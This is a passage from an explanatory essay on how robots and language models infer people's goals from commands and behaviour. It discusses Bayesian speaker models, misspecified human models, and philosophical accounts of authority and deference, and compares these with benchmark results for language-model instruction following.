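The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest being 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, she could take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she picked the slightly better one. The other routes in the robot's set were all shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that she liked long routes and lava.

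Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's set too large rather than too small, since this makes the case in the last row less likely. They have not tested this advice, and it would not have helped in the café, where the robot's set included an option the person didn't have. They also suggest that the robot check its set with the person. If it can't, it can treat the menu as another unknown. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.5 to coffee having been available gives tea-lover a probability of 0.61 after one order. This still requires the robot's model to include the possibility that coffee had run out.

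### Unequal reliability and systematic bias

People are more reliable in some forms of communication than in others. Suppose the cook says "forks" while clumsily steering the robot towards the spoons with a joystick. If the robot assumes β = 1 for both, her word and her steering cancel out, and the probability of roast stays at 0.5. If it knows that β is 2 for her words and 0.1 for her steering, the probability rises to 0.87.

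Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each type of feedback. In their simulations, they estimated it from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. They also tested the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations using slippery controls but could easily compare two trajectories. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations and made little difference for the comparisons. It helped most when the robot also chose which type of feedback to request, since a robot that overrates demonstrations will keep requesting them.

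The calibration requires people to pursue an objective someone else gave them, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own. The study also did not include language. A designer could estimate β for commands by asking people to direct a robot through a task with a known goal, but that β might not apply to a hurried request at dinner.

Some errors are systematic. A cook who overestimates the robot's balance may tell it to carry ten plates at once, and the robot may conclude that she doesn't mind broken plates. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with consistent biases, estimating β helped with those who were short-sighted but not with those who were too optimistic about outcomes. Even for the short-sighted, a robot with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

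*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward because she can't see the larger one further away. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her. The robot would do better with a model of short-sighted people, but its designer would have to know that she had this bias. Researchers have modeled several biases, including some in how people treat delay and risk, but no list of biases will be complete.

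### People who teach and people who don't

A person may also choose her behaviour to inform the robot. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees its owner keep to the pavement. If she is just going somewhere and grass is allowed, she takes each route half the time, so seeing her on the pavement raises the probability that grass is forbidden from one half to two thirds. If she is teaching the robot and grass is allowed, she will walk on the grass to show that it is. A robot that assumes she is teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

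Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is worse than making the opposite mistake. Suppose a robot responds as well as possible to a person who isn't teaching. If she starts to teach, the result should be at least as good, because teaching means choosing behaviour that helps this robot. If she doesn't teach but the robot starts to expect it, the result can't improve, because the robot's original response was already the best one.

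They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half simply played, and the other half knew that a learner would watch them and earn them extra points. The results confirmed the theorem. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the other robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

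Part of the reason may be that people differ. The model of a teacher fitted better than the model of an ordinary player for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour much better, but giving this mixture to the robot didn't improve its inferences. This can happen when a model gets better at predicting behaviour that would reveal the objective under any model, but worse at predicting ambiguous behaviour, where the robot needs the model to infer the objective.

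It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that people giving demonstrations aren't teaching. This assumption is harder to apply to commands, because a person giving a command is always trying to affect what the listener does. Milli and Dragan's "literal" robot also differs from a literal listener, since it still infers an objective from the person's choices. In the mushroom experiment, reasoning about the guide's purpose did help with instructions, and inferring her horizon reduced the risk of reading too much into them.

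### The same command again

As with the repeated "no water", a robot that treats every order as independent can overcount the evidence. If the cook says "forks" five times at one table, the robot's probability for roast reaches 0.993. That figure is right if she made five separate choices, but if she chose once and repeated herself, the probability should stay at 0.731.

The robot can allow for both possibilities. Let q be the probability that she makes a fresh choice each time she speaks, instead of repeating her last order. If q = 0.2, the probability of hearing "forks" again is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.946 if the dinner is roast, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.854 if it is soup. Each repetition multiplies the odds of roast by only 1.11, and after five orders for forks the probability of roast is 0.80.

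Lowering β instead would be a poor fix. To get 0.80 from five orders treated as independent, the robot would need a β of about 0.28, and a single order would then raise the probability of roast to only 0.57. Modelling repetition avoids this, but q is hard to estimate because a repeated order and a fresh one use the same words, so the robot has to rely on context. Five orders for forks on different evenings are probably separate decisions, while five within a minute probably aren't.

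A speaker can also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a cook who is still learning English always says "spoons" when she means forks, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong meal after ten orders, because it treats one repeated mistake as ten independent choices. To prevent this, its model needs a variable for what she thinks the word means, which stays the same from one order to the next.

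### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any data and any model of a person with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward weights are far from the ones the robot infers. Their construction is contrived, because the person deviates from the model only at the actions in the data.

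They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ be the true weights, θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate, and D the average difference between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. Under a condition called *strong log-concavity*, there is a constant c for which:

expected ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Halving the error in the model then halves this limit on the error in the weights. Roughly, the condition means that once raising a weight has made an option less attractive, raising it further can't make the option more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that many ordinary biases satisfy it, though they give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. In a lunar-landing game, they trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the robot's model came closer to this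 policy, its estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved.

Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. They argue that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of error. Multiplying all the weights by 100 moves them a long way without changing which policies are better, while two sets of tiny weights can be very close yet rank every policy in opposite orders. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and rely on a condition without establishing whether it usually holds. Skalse and Abate instead compare reward functions by how they rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

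The two analyses are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask what a model can guarantee for every reward function a person might have, while the encouraging result of Hong and colleagues concerns average error under a condition on how people choose. The disagreement is over whether real people deviate from the models in harmless ways, and ten players of one game are weak evidence that they do. Both analyses cover choices like an order that names an action, so their results apply to the order model too. For an ordinary sentence, the robot can also be wrong about the grounding and about which other sentences the speaker considered, and neither analysis bounds those errors.

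## Whether a command is only evidence

Even a robot with a perfect model of the speaker would treat her order only as evidence of what she wants, much as it treated the carpet without footprints. Many philosophers think this misses the point of giving an order. A parent who says "Because I told you to" is offering the order itself as a reason, not as a sign that there are other reasons.

The evidential view behind the models has three premises:

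1. The speaker has an objective that does not depend on the command.
2. The command carries information about that objective.
3. The agent should do whatever best serves the objective, given all its evidence.

Philosophers of law have long debated a similar view. Hurd's 1991 article *Challenging Authority* distinguishes advice, requests and commands. Advice to take an umbrella is a reason to believe that it will rain, and the rain is the reason to take the umbrella. A request adds a new reason, which the listener weighs against the others. A mother who commands her son to take an umbrella means her order to settle the matter, whatever his reasons for not taking one.

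Hurd argues that a rational person acts on the balance of reasons, and that no command can require them to act against it. If a legislature decrees that all contracts must be in writing, its decree is at best evidence that there are good reasons for written contracts, such as preventing fraud. This evidential view is easier to defend for robots than for legislatures, because a household order is evidence about what the person giving it wants, which that person usually knows better than anyone else, while a law, on Hurd's view, is evidence about what morality requires.

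### Requests that carry no information

The second premise fails if the speaker's words are unrelated to what she wants. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative*, imagines a man who is paid five dollars to ask Val for a book he doesn't want. If Val knows about the payment, she learns nothing about his wishes from the request, and it gives her no reason to hand over the book. If she doesn't know, she reasonably but mistakenly concludes that he wants the book, and she acts reasonably in giving it to him.

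Weltman uses the case to defend what he calls the *epistemic account*, on which a request gives reasons only by revealing information. He admits that almost nobody else writing on the subject likes it. The account does explain why the same words can matter more from one person than from another. A man whose wife asks him to collect their child from school learns that she is busy, but if an acquaintance asks him to collect her child, he learns that something serious has probably happened.

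### Giving a reason and pointing one out

The first premise is harder to defend. Suppose a guide's party has split up on a mountain, and she sends everyone a message to meet at the east hut, though the west hut would have done just as well. Once everyone has read the message, the east hut is the right place to go, even though she hasn't reported any advantage of it. If she had written "east hut" in her notebook and forgotten to send the message, a walker who found the notebook would know her wishes just as well, but he would have no reason to expect the others there.

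David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) starts from a humbler example. You have no reason to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest you. Then its author asks you to read it, and suddenly you have one. Enoch separates three ways of giving somebody a reason:

- *Epistemic* reason-giving points out a reason that already applies.
- *Triggering* changes the facts so that a standing reason comes into play. A shopkeeper who raises a price gives her customers a reason to buy less.
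- *Robust* reason-giving is the kind found in requests, where the speaker seems to create a reason by asking.

In a 2012 Jotwell review of a companion paper, Brian Bix explains that Enoch treats robust reason-giving as a special case of triggering. The listener already has a conditional reason, such as "if a friend asks for a small favour, do it", and the request makes the condition true. The speaker must also intend to give a reason, and the listener must recognise that intention and respond to it.

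A Bayesian can account for the hut example by including coordination in the objective. Suppose a walker's reward is 1 if he ends up with the rest of the party and 0 otherwise. Before the guide's message, each hut has an expected reward of 0.5. If he is 95 per cent sure that the others will follow her message to go to the east hut, the expected reward is 0.95 for that hut and 0.05 for the west hut. The message has changed his forecast of where the others will be, but not the reward function or his estimate of it. This reply is therefore inconsistent with the idea that a command matters only as evidence about the objective. An agent that updated its beliefs about the guide's wishes, but had no model of how her words affect other people, would still think the two huts equally good.

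The draft can be handled similarly, by assuming that the speaker wants people to do as she asks. For the robot, the designer adds a bonus k to the reward of whatever action the speaker orders. At the third table in the dinner example, the expected reward for forks was 0.462 higher than for the spoons the human had just ordered. If k exceeds 0.462, the robot fetches the spoons.

The size of this bonus, k, is difficult to infer. If the speaker expects the robot to obey, k adds the same amount to every order she could give, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann rule and the robot can't learn it from her orders, however many she gives. The robot would have to learn it from her reaction to being disobeyed, or from a description. A designer can also make k large enough to produce any amount of obedience, and then the evidential view no longer predicts anything that its critics would deny. The first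 premise is reduced to the claim that the speaker had a standing preference before she spoke. That preference has the same form as Enoch's conditional reason, and which action best serves it depends on whether she has given the order.

A person may have no preference before she gives a command. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may find some options impossible to compare. Someone choosing between green and blue for her hall may prefer neither until she says "green". A robot that gave each colour a probability of 0.5 before she spoke would be uncertain about a preference she didn't yet have.

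Theories of what imperatives mean also bear on the first premise. The linguist Paul Portner proposes that an imperative adds an item to the listener's to-do list, which becomes a standard for judging the listener's actions. Magdalena Kaufmann proposes that "Go to the east hut" means something close to "You should go to the east hut", and that it presupposes that the speaker is in a position to know. Kaufmann's analysis fits the evidential view better, but it doesn't follow from either theory that the listener has, or lacks, a reason to go. As Weltman points out, what makes an utterance a request is a separate question from what gives it any force as a reason.

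### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz makes the best-known challenge to the third premise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He considers two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base his decision on the reasons that apply to them, and they should act on the decision because he has made it. If one of them weighed the decision alongside her original reasons, she would count those reasons twice, because the decision already reflects them. Raz therefore argues that a legitimate directive *pre-empts* the reasons it rests on, replacing them in the listener's deliberation.

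According to this account's *normal justification thesis*, a directive is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. The thesis concerns how well directives work in general, so a particular decision can bind people even if it is mistaken. An arbitrator, for example, could not settle disputes if the rulings bound only those who agreed with them. In a later article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many people found the account implausible, and he modifies parts of it while defending the rest.

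According to Hurd, we can count both advice and the evidence behind it. A thermometer reading and the ice on a lake both result from the cold, she argues, and nobody would say we have to ignore one of them. She thinks the same holds for financial advice and the market reports that led the adviser to give it.

A small calculation shows where she goes wrong. The guide and one walker come to a fork in fog, and each path is equally likely to lead to the hut. The guide remembers that it was the right-hand path, and his memory is correct 70 per cent of the time. After hearing this, she takes a compass bearing, which is correct 95 per cent of the time, and it favours the left. If their errors are independent, the odds on the left-hand path are 19 × 3/7, or about 8.1 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

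If she now tells him that she is 89 per cent sure of the left-hand path, he should be 89 per cent sure too. Her figure already includes his memory, and counting his memory again would give him 78 per cent. In this case, Raz's double counting is simply a mistake in arithmetic. The thermometer and the ice are a different case, because the thermometer doesn't get its reading from the ice. Financial advice is like the guide's figure, since the adviser has already used the market reports.

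### Deference without pre-emption

One piece of evidence *screens off* another if the second no longer changes the probabilities once you know the first. The guide's figure screens off the walker's memory. Screening can also go the other way, as the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes. If the walker could see the compass and read it as well as the guide, her opinion would add nothing to what he knew.

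Most orders don't come with a probability. Suppose the guide says only "Go left", and the walker has already told her what he remembers, so she has his evidence as well as her own. If she reasons correctly and wants what he wants, his memory can still make him less confident, but it shouldn't change what he does. Going left was the best choice on every set of evidence that would have led her to give the order, so it is also the best choice on average over those sets. The theorem that an inferring robot always obeys a perfectly rational human relies on the same step.

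The walker therefore follows the order without excluding any of his own evidence. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of pre-emption with a similar argument. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically gains a reason to think that somebody has already evaluated her evidence better than she could, so she should stop relying on it directly.

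### Clear mistakes

The two views have different implications when the authority seems to have made a mistake. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction, a total without one is clearly wrong, however small the error. A total that is off by thousands may look plausible until somebody adds the column again. Raz leaves open whether a clear mistake releases people from a directive, but he points out that they can notice such a mistake without going through the reasoning again.

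A Bayesian listener treats a clearly mistaken command by the same rule as any other. Suppose the left-hand path visibly drops into a valley, although the hut is higher up, and the walker thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the guide has altitude sickness. A healthy guide would send him down such a path one time in a thousand, and a sick guide would do so half the time. If she orders him to take it, the probability that she is sick rises to 91 per cent, so the conditions for screening off no longer hold and his own evidence counts again. Milder doubts have a smaller effect, but always some, so he can never completely stop considering whether she is right.

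This vigilance has advantages. Grundmann concedes in *Preemptive Authority* that when an expert's claim seems outrageous to a layperson, that appears to be a perfect reason to doubt that any expertise lies behind it, though he goes on to defend pre-emption. A worse possibility is an expert who abuses people's trust, as the title of *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, a paper that attacks pre-emption, suggests. People who have set aside all their own reasons will find it hard to notice this abuse.

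But a listener who overrates his own judgement will see mistakes that aren't there. Hurd describes a driver who waits at a red light at two in the morning, with perfect visibility and nothing moving. If the light is only evidence that it is unsafe to go, what the driver can see outweighs it. People who know that an institution is fallible will sometimes disagree with it and disobey. Hurd reports the legal theorist Larry Alexander's argument that if their errors would be more serious than the institution's, it is better to have an institution that demands obedience, even if its decisions are really only evidence. The same argument would favour giving a badly calibrated robot a fixed rule of obedience.

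### The right to decide badly

A woman who wants a garden full of flowers tells her gardener to plant the roses in deep shade. The gardener knows they will hardly bloom there. If the order is only evidence of what she wants, he should plant them in the sun, but most people would say the decision is hers because it is her garden.

On Raz's account, the gardener should follow this instruction too, even though it is a mistake, if her instructions usually lead to better results than his own judgement. If she chooses badly every year, the account gives him no reason to follow it, because Raz also ties authority to good results. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes a related objection about governments, that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture the conditions under which a democracy is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that the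 soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Hurd takes the opposite view, that a majority vote matters only as evidence of which rules are right.

Weltman discusses a case in which knowing what somebody wants isn't enough to justify acting on it. You know that your friend plans to ask you to stop her from ordering unhealthy food when you eat out together, but she hasn't asked yet. If you interrupt when she orders a bucket of chips, you are being objectionably paternalistic, even though you are right about her wishes. Weltman replies that a request can also be a way of giving consent, and that the consent is what would make interrupting acceptable. Your friend could have consented without requesting anything.

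His reply preserves the epistemic account of requests, but he accepts that some utterances change what other people are permitted to do. A robot could be certain that its owner wants it to open her letters and still have to wait until she says it may. A posterior over her objectives doesn't represent that permission, so the designer has to add it as a separate condition.

### Norms attached to a role

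Zhi-Xuan, who also led the work on CLIPS, and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant rather than the preferences of whoever is using it. People's preferences are still evidence about those standards. For example, someone who judges which of two answers is more helpful is applying a standard of helpfulness, not reporting what she would like for herself.

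They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, or that she wants the same things in every setting. When she has to choose between options that can't be compared, it helps her decide without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them change without manipulating her. It may also refuse to help her harm others.

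This replaces the first premise and changes the third, but keeps the second. The assistant still has to learn what each person wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend structured models of human decision-making for this. How to help, given those wants, is a separate question, and the assistant's role determines the answer. A good gardener would say that the roses need sun and, if the owner insisted, plant them in the shade. A robot might infer such standards from behaviour, as the newcomer among the apple-pickers inferred a group's norms, but it would be inferring how people expect an assistant to act, not only what its owner wants.

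The paper still treats reward functions as suitable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Most experiments with Bayesian models of instruction involve such tasks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to know exactly what the standards for a general assistant should be, and their suggestions can conflict. If a man who values his health tells his assistant to order a third bottle of wine, respect for his autonomy favours ordering it, while respect for his deeper values favours at least an objection. A waiter's role and a nurse's role would call for different responses, and people haven't yet agreed which a household robot should resemble.

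## Explicit inference compared with language models that follow instructions directly

A robot using CLIPS stores a probability for each goal its partner might have and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever she speaks or moves. Most assistants built on language models don't store such a list of probabilities. Their developers train a network on large amounts of text and then on examples of good responses to requests. The network turns a person's words, and any other information it has about the situation, directly into a reply or an action. Researchers call this *end-to-end instruction following*. If the network infers what the person wants, it does so within its weights or in reasoning that it writes out before answering.

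The two approaches can still give the same answers. Suppose a network has learned from thousands of kitchens in which a cook standing by the stove asked for "the pan", and in 80 per cent of them she wanted the frying pan. The prediction with the smallest average error is 0.8, which is also what Bayes' rule would give from those frequencies. *Everything Is Prediction*, which interprets modern machine learning as Bayesian inference, applies the same reasoning to language models. If the training text comes from a mixture of hidden "concepts" z, the best prediction of the next word is:

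P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | z) · P(z | text so far)

What a speaker wants could be one of these hidden variables. But the network outputs only the sum, so nobody can read the posterior, P(z | text so far), directly from its answer.

Real language models fit this description only partly. In the dinner example, two commands for forks and one for spoons give the same probability of roast in any order, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods. A language model's predictions can change with the order of the examples in its prompt, so it isn't computing an exact posterior in such cases.

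### What each approach needs

| | Explicit inference | Direct instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Language it can interpret | Utterances that its speaker model covers | Almost any sentence |
| Parts built by hand | Goals, actions and their effects, speaker model | Few, but training takes a great deal of data |
| Non-verbal evidence | Any action the planner can score | Actions described in text or shown in images |
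| Probabilities | Follow from the model, and are only as good as the model | Have to be requested or estimated from its answers |
| Tracing a mistake | To a prior, a likelihood or a plan | To written reasoning, which may not match the answer |
| Computation | Grows with the number of goals and plans | Grows with the amount of text read and written |

A language model can respond to "don't open the red door", which the speaker model in CLIPS can't represent. But if the cook often misspeaks, the designer of an explicit system can lower β and calculate what will change, while the user of a language model can only describe the cook in the prompt and test how the model responds.

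Developers of language models also write down how they want requests interpreted, but in prose. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow explicit instructions and reasonably address implied intent without overstepping. Both companies ask for pragmatic inference but leave the model to judge how probable a reading must be before acting on it.

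### A speaker who means only what she says

Language models are often good at filling in what a speaker leaves out, but they are worse at noticing when they should stop doing so. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in three models from 2025, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models followed written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks on a grid, and some instructions left out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for two blocks beside it, without giving their colour. Builders usually assume that a new stack matches the last one, so they would use blue.

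Two speakers each gave eight complete instructions and 12 incomplete ones. "Pragmatic Pia" left out a detail only when the usual assumption was right. For "Literal Lisa", the assumption was wrong in eight of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn whose omissions to trust. Each model went through 30 sessions of 40 instructions, and the researchers varied which speaker came first.

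In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, they could instead ask one question per structure. They gained 10 points for each correct structure, lost 10 for each wrong one, and lost 5 for each question.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual assumption with Pia | 98% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
| Made the usual assumption with Lisa | 79% | 92.4% | 70% |
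| Drop in confidence with Lisa | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Questions to Pia, per 20 instructions | 0.25 | 8.5 | 11.75 |
| Questions to Lisa, per 20 instructions | 0 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Correct structures in the second experiment | 73.1% | 89.4% | 85.6% |

All three models stayed confident about complete instructions from both speakers, so they didn't treat Lisa as unreliable in general. GPT-5.1 adapted much as people did in an earlier version of the experiment. Gemini's confidence also fell, but it stayed low for Pia when she followed Lisa, which was unusual in people. Claude's responses hardly differed between the speakers.

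This awareness had almost no effect on their questions. A builder that guesses correctly with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking earns 5, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. The usual assumption is always right for Pia and right a third of the time for Lisa. Over the 24 incomplete instructions, a builder that made no other mistakes would earn 180 points by asking only Lisa, 120 by always asking and 80 by never asking.

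An explicit listener could very quickly learn whom to ask. Suppose it considers only these two kinds of speaker and thinks them equally likely. At the first omission, the usual assumption has a 0.67 probability of being right, so the listener asks. If the answer matches the assumption, the odds that the speaker is Pia rise to 3 to 1, the next assumption has a 0.83 probability of being right, and the listener stops asking. If the answer doesn't match, the speaker must be Lisa, and the listener keeps asking.

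People in the earlier experiment could also type questions, although they received no reply and gained nothing by asking. Forty of them, half the sample, asked at least one. Those forty asked questions about 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's, a difference about twice as large as Claude's. The comparison slightly favours people because it leaves out the other half, who never asked anything, much like GPT-5.1.

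At the end of each session, Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers. All three described Pia as easier to follow, which reflected a real difference between the speakers, but they wrongly attributed it to Lisa leaving out more information. Other models may do worse, since the researchers dropped Grok-4.1 and a Llama model after a pilot in which both models' confidence stayed at the maximum whatever the instruction.

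### With and without worked examples

*Tomcat*, Saad and colleagues' language-model agent for the gem puzzles, receives the grid, the person's movements and her instruction. It states whether the instruction is clear, works out which gem she wants and lists the actions that she and the agent should each take. Of the 20 instructions, eight were clear, six left something out and six had more than one possible meaning.

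The reported match with human performance depends on how much help the models received:

| Correctly identified the person's goal | Seven worked examples and extra rules | Same information as participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% |
| People | – | 80% |

The 52 participants were students with scientific or technical backgrounds, and each worked through ten scenarios after seeing two solved ones. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o also put the whole plan in the right order slightly more often than the participants did, 75 per cent against 71. But each model answered each scenario only once, so GPT-4o's lead in identifying goals is a single scenario. When given the same information as the participants, the two better models scored 20 to 30 points lower. That comparison isn't quite equal either, because the participants watched animations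 while the models read grids of symbols.

The longer prompt shows a model how to reason from movements and words to a goal. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could evidently follow that method when shown it, but didn't reliably use it on their own. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures in the last column may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Whether more evidence helps

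An explicit system should become more accurate as it sees more of a person's actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same when actions are their only evidence. In each problem, the model received the rules of a small world, a list of possible goals (14.5 on average) and some of the actions an agent had taken towards one of them. The four worlds included one about stacking blocks and one about delivering packages. The model had to give each goal a score, with the scores adding up to one.

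The comparison method is based on *landmarks*, which are actions that anyone pursuing a certain goal must take at some point. It scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have already appeared. In the table, an answer is accurate if the true goal has the top score, even if other goals tie with it. An accurate answer scores lower on precision when several goals are tied.

| | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions | Precision with all actions |
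|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

GPT-4o barely improved when given ten times as many actions, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, improved a great deal. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead over the landmark method is misleading, though, because it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and its precision was lower.

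Surprisingly, the small model GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The most likely explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B wrote much more. It produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, hardly more than the answer required. The prompt also required the models to give their scores before their explanation, so GPT-OSS-20B probably worked through the evidence before it answered, while GPT-5.4 mostly didn't. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help. Until somebody tests that, the results are better evidence about models that answer immediately than about what GPT-5.4 can do.

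Another weakness of the prompt was that it didn't mention that some of the agent's actions might be missing from the list. In one problem, GPT-OSS-20B concluded that the listed actions were impossible in sequence and that it couldn't infer anything, and it gave every goal the same score.

GPT-4o's explanations were a poor guide to its scores. One contained the false claim that no goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. Another identified facts that distinguished the goals, but GPT-4o then gave every goal the same score. It also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list. List order can't affect an explicit posterior unless the designer builds in that effect.

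The landmark method was also faster, averaging 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per problem depending on the world. GPT-4o took 5 to 12 seconds, and GPT-OSS-20B, running on the researchers' own computer, often took more than 100. The commercial models cost one or two cents per problem. But the landmark method required someone to write the rules of each world in a planning language first, and the researchers also gave those rules to the language models.

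### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Developers can also try to train a language model to update better. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues used a task in which an assistant recommends flights over several rounds to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. After each round, the assistant learns which flight the user preferred. Ordinary language models improved less over the rounds than people or a Bayesian assistant did. Training models to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations improved the models' own recommendations, and the improvement carried over to tasks they hadn't been trained on.

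The researchers knew the right answers, but they trained the model on a Bayesian assistant's guesses, some of which were wrong. The guesses are more consistent, so the model can learn from them sooner. Suppose a user has chosen a cheap direct flight over an expensive one with a stop. This doesn't show whether she cares more about price or about stops. She then has to choose between a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive direct one. If 60 per cent of such users care more about price, the Bayesian assistant recommends the cheap flight every time. The right answer is the cheap flight for 60 per cent of users and the direct one for the rest, so training on right answers gives the model conflicting examples of what looks like the same situation. With enough data it would learn the 60 to 40 split and make the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant, but this would take longer. The drawback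 of the guesses is that each one gives only the best recommendation, without the assistant's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines three of these models: the original, one trained on correct answers, and one trained on the Bayesian's answers. It separates an assistant's belief about the user from the recommendation based on that belief. A model could choose sensibly given its beliefs and still serve the user badly if those beliefs are wrong.

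Another way to make the beliefs visible is to train the model to write them down. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a Bayesian teacher that keeps a probability distribution, asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates on the answer. A student language model learns to copy the teacher's actions and beliefs. When it recommends a film, for example, it first writes its estimate of how much the user cares about each of eight features, then writes the resulting score for every film and recommends the highest-scoring one. A user who disagrees with the recommendation could see whether the estimates or the arithmetic were wrong, provided the model acts on what it has written.

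Language models can also be trained to compare an utterance with alternatives, as a pragmatic listener does in the lake example. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models write practice questions about implied meaning and answer them with a script that prompted this comparison. Next, they trained the models to give the same answers without the script, and then used reinforcement learning in which the model judged its own answers.

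On three tests of implied meaning, accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Qwen3-14B, and the larger model came within one point of human estimates on each test. Much of the gain came simply from practising on such questions. On two of the tests, the larger model gained 4.1 and 3.8 points with the full training, and 3.0 and 1.7 points with the same training minus the comparison of alternatives. The remaining differences are small relative to the statistical uncertainty. Because the questions had agreed answers, the study doesn't show that the models learned how confident to be in their answers.

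### Stating the intent before acting

A language model can write down a guess at the person's goal before it chooses an action, without assigning any probabilities. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called FISER, for Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning. The model first infers the person's goal from her words and earlier actions, then works out what it should do to serve that goal. The paper tested FISER on *HandMeThat* (2023), a collection of household scenes in text. In each scene, a person takes several steps towards a goal she never states, then makes a request such as "hand me the dusty one". FISER did 70 per cent better than the strongest prompting method it was compared with.

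A later study gives much less impressive figures for newer models. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, compared FISER with a method of their own. CEMIR doesn't ask the model to state an intent. Instead, it uses two other networks to add a short narrative and an invented picture for each of the person's actions. The researchers ran both methods on 400 scenes with four models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. A run succeeded if the robot picked out the right object within seven steps. These are the results for GPT-5:

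| What the request requires | FISER | CEMIR |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the words literally | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Inferring the goal from earlier actions | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Also reasoning about the choice of words | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Knowing preferences that the scene leaves open | 7.3% | 8.0% |

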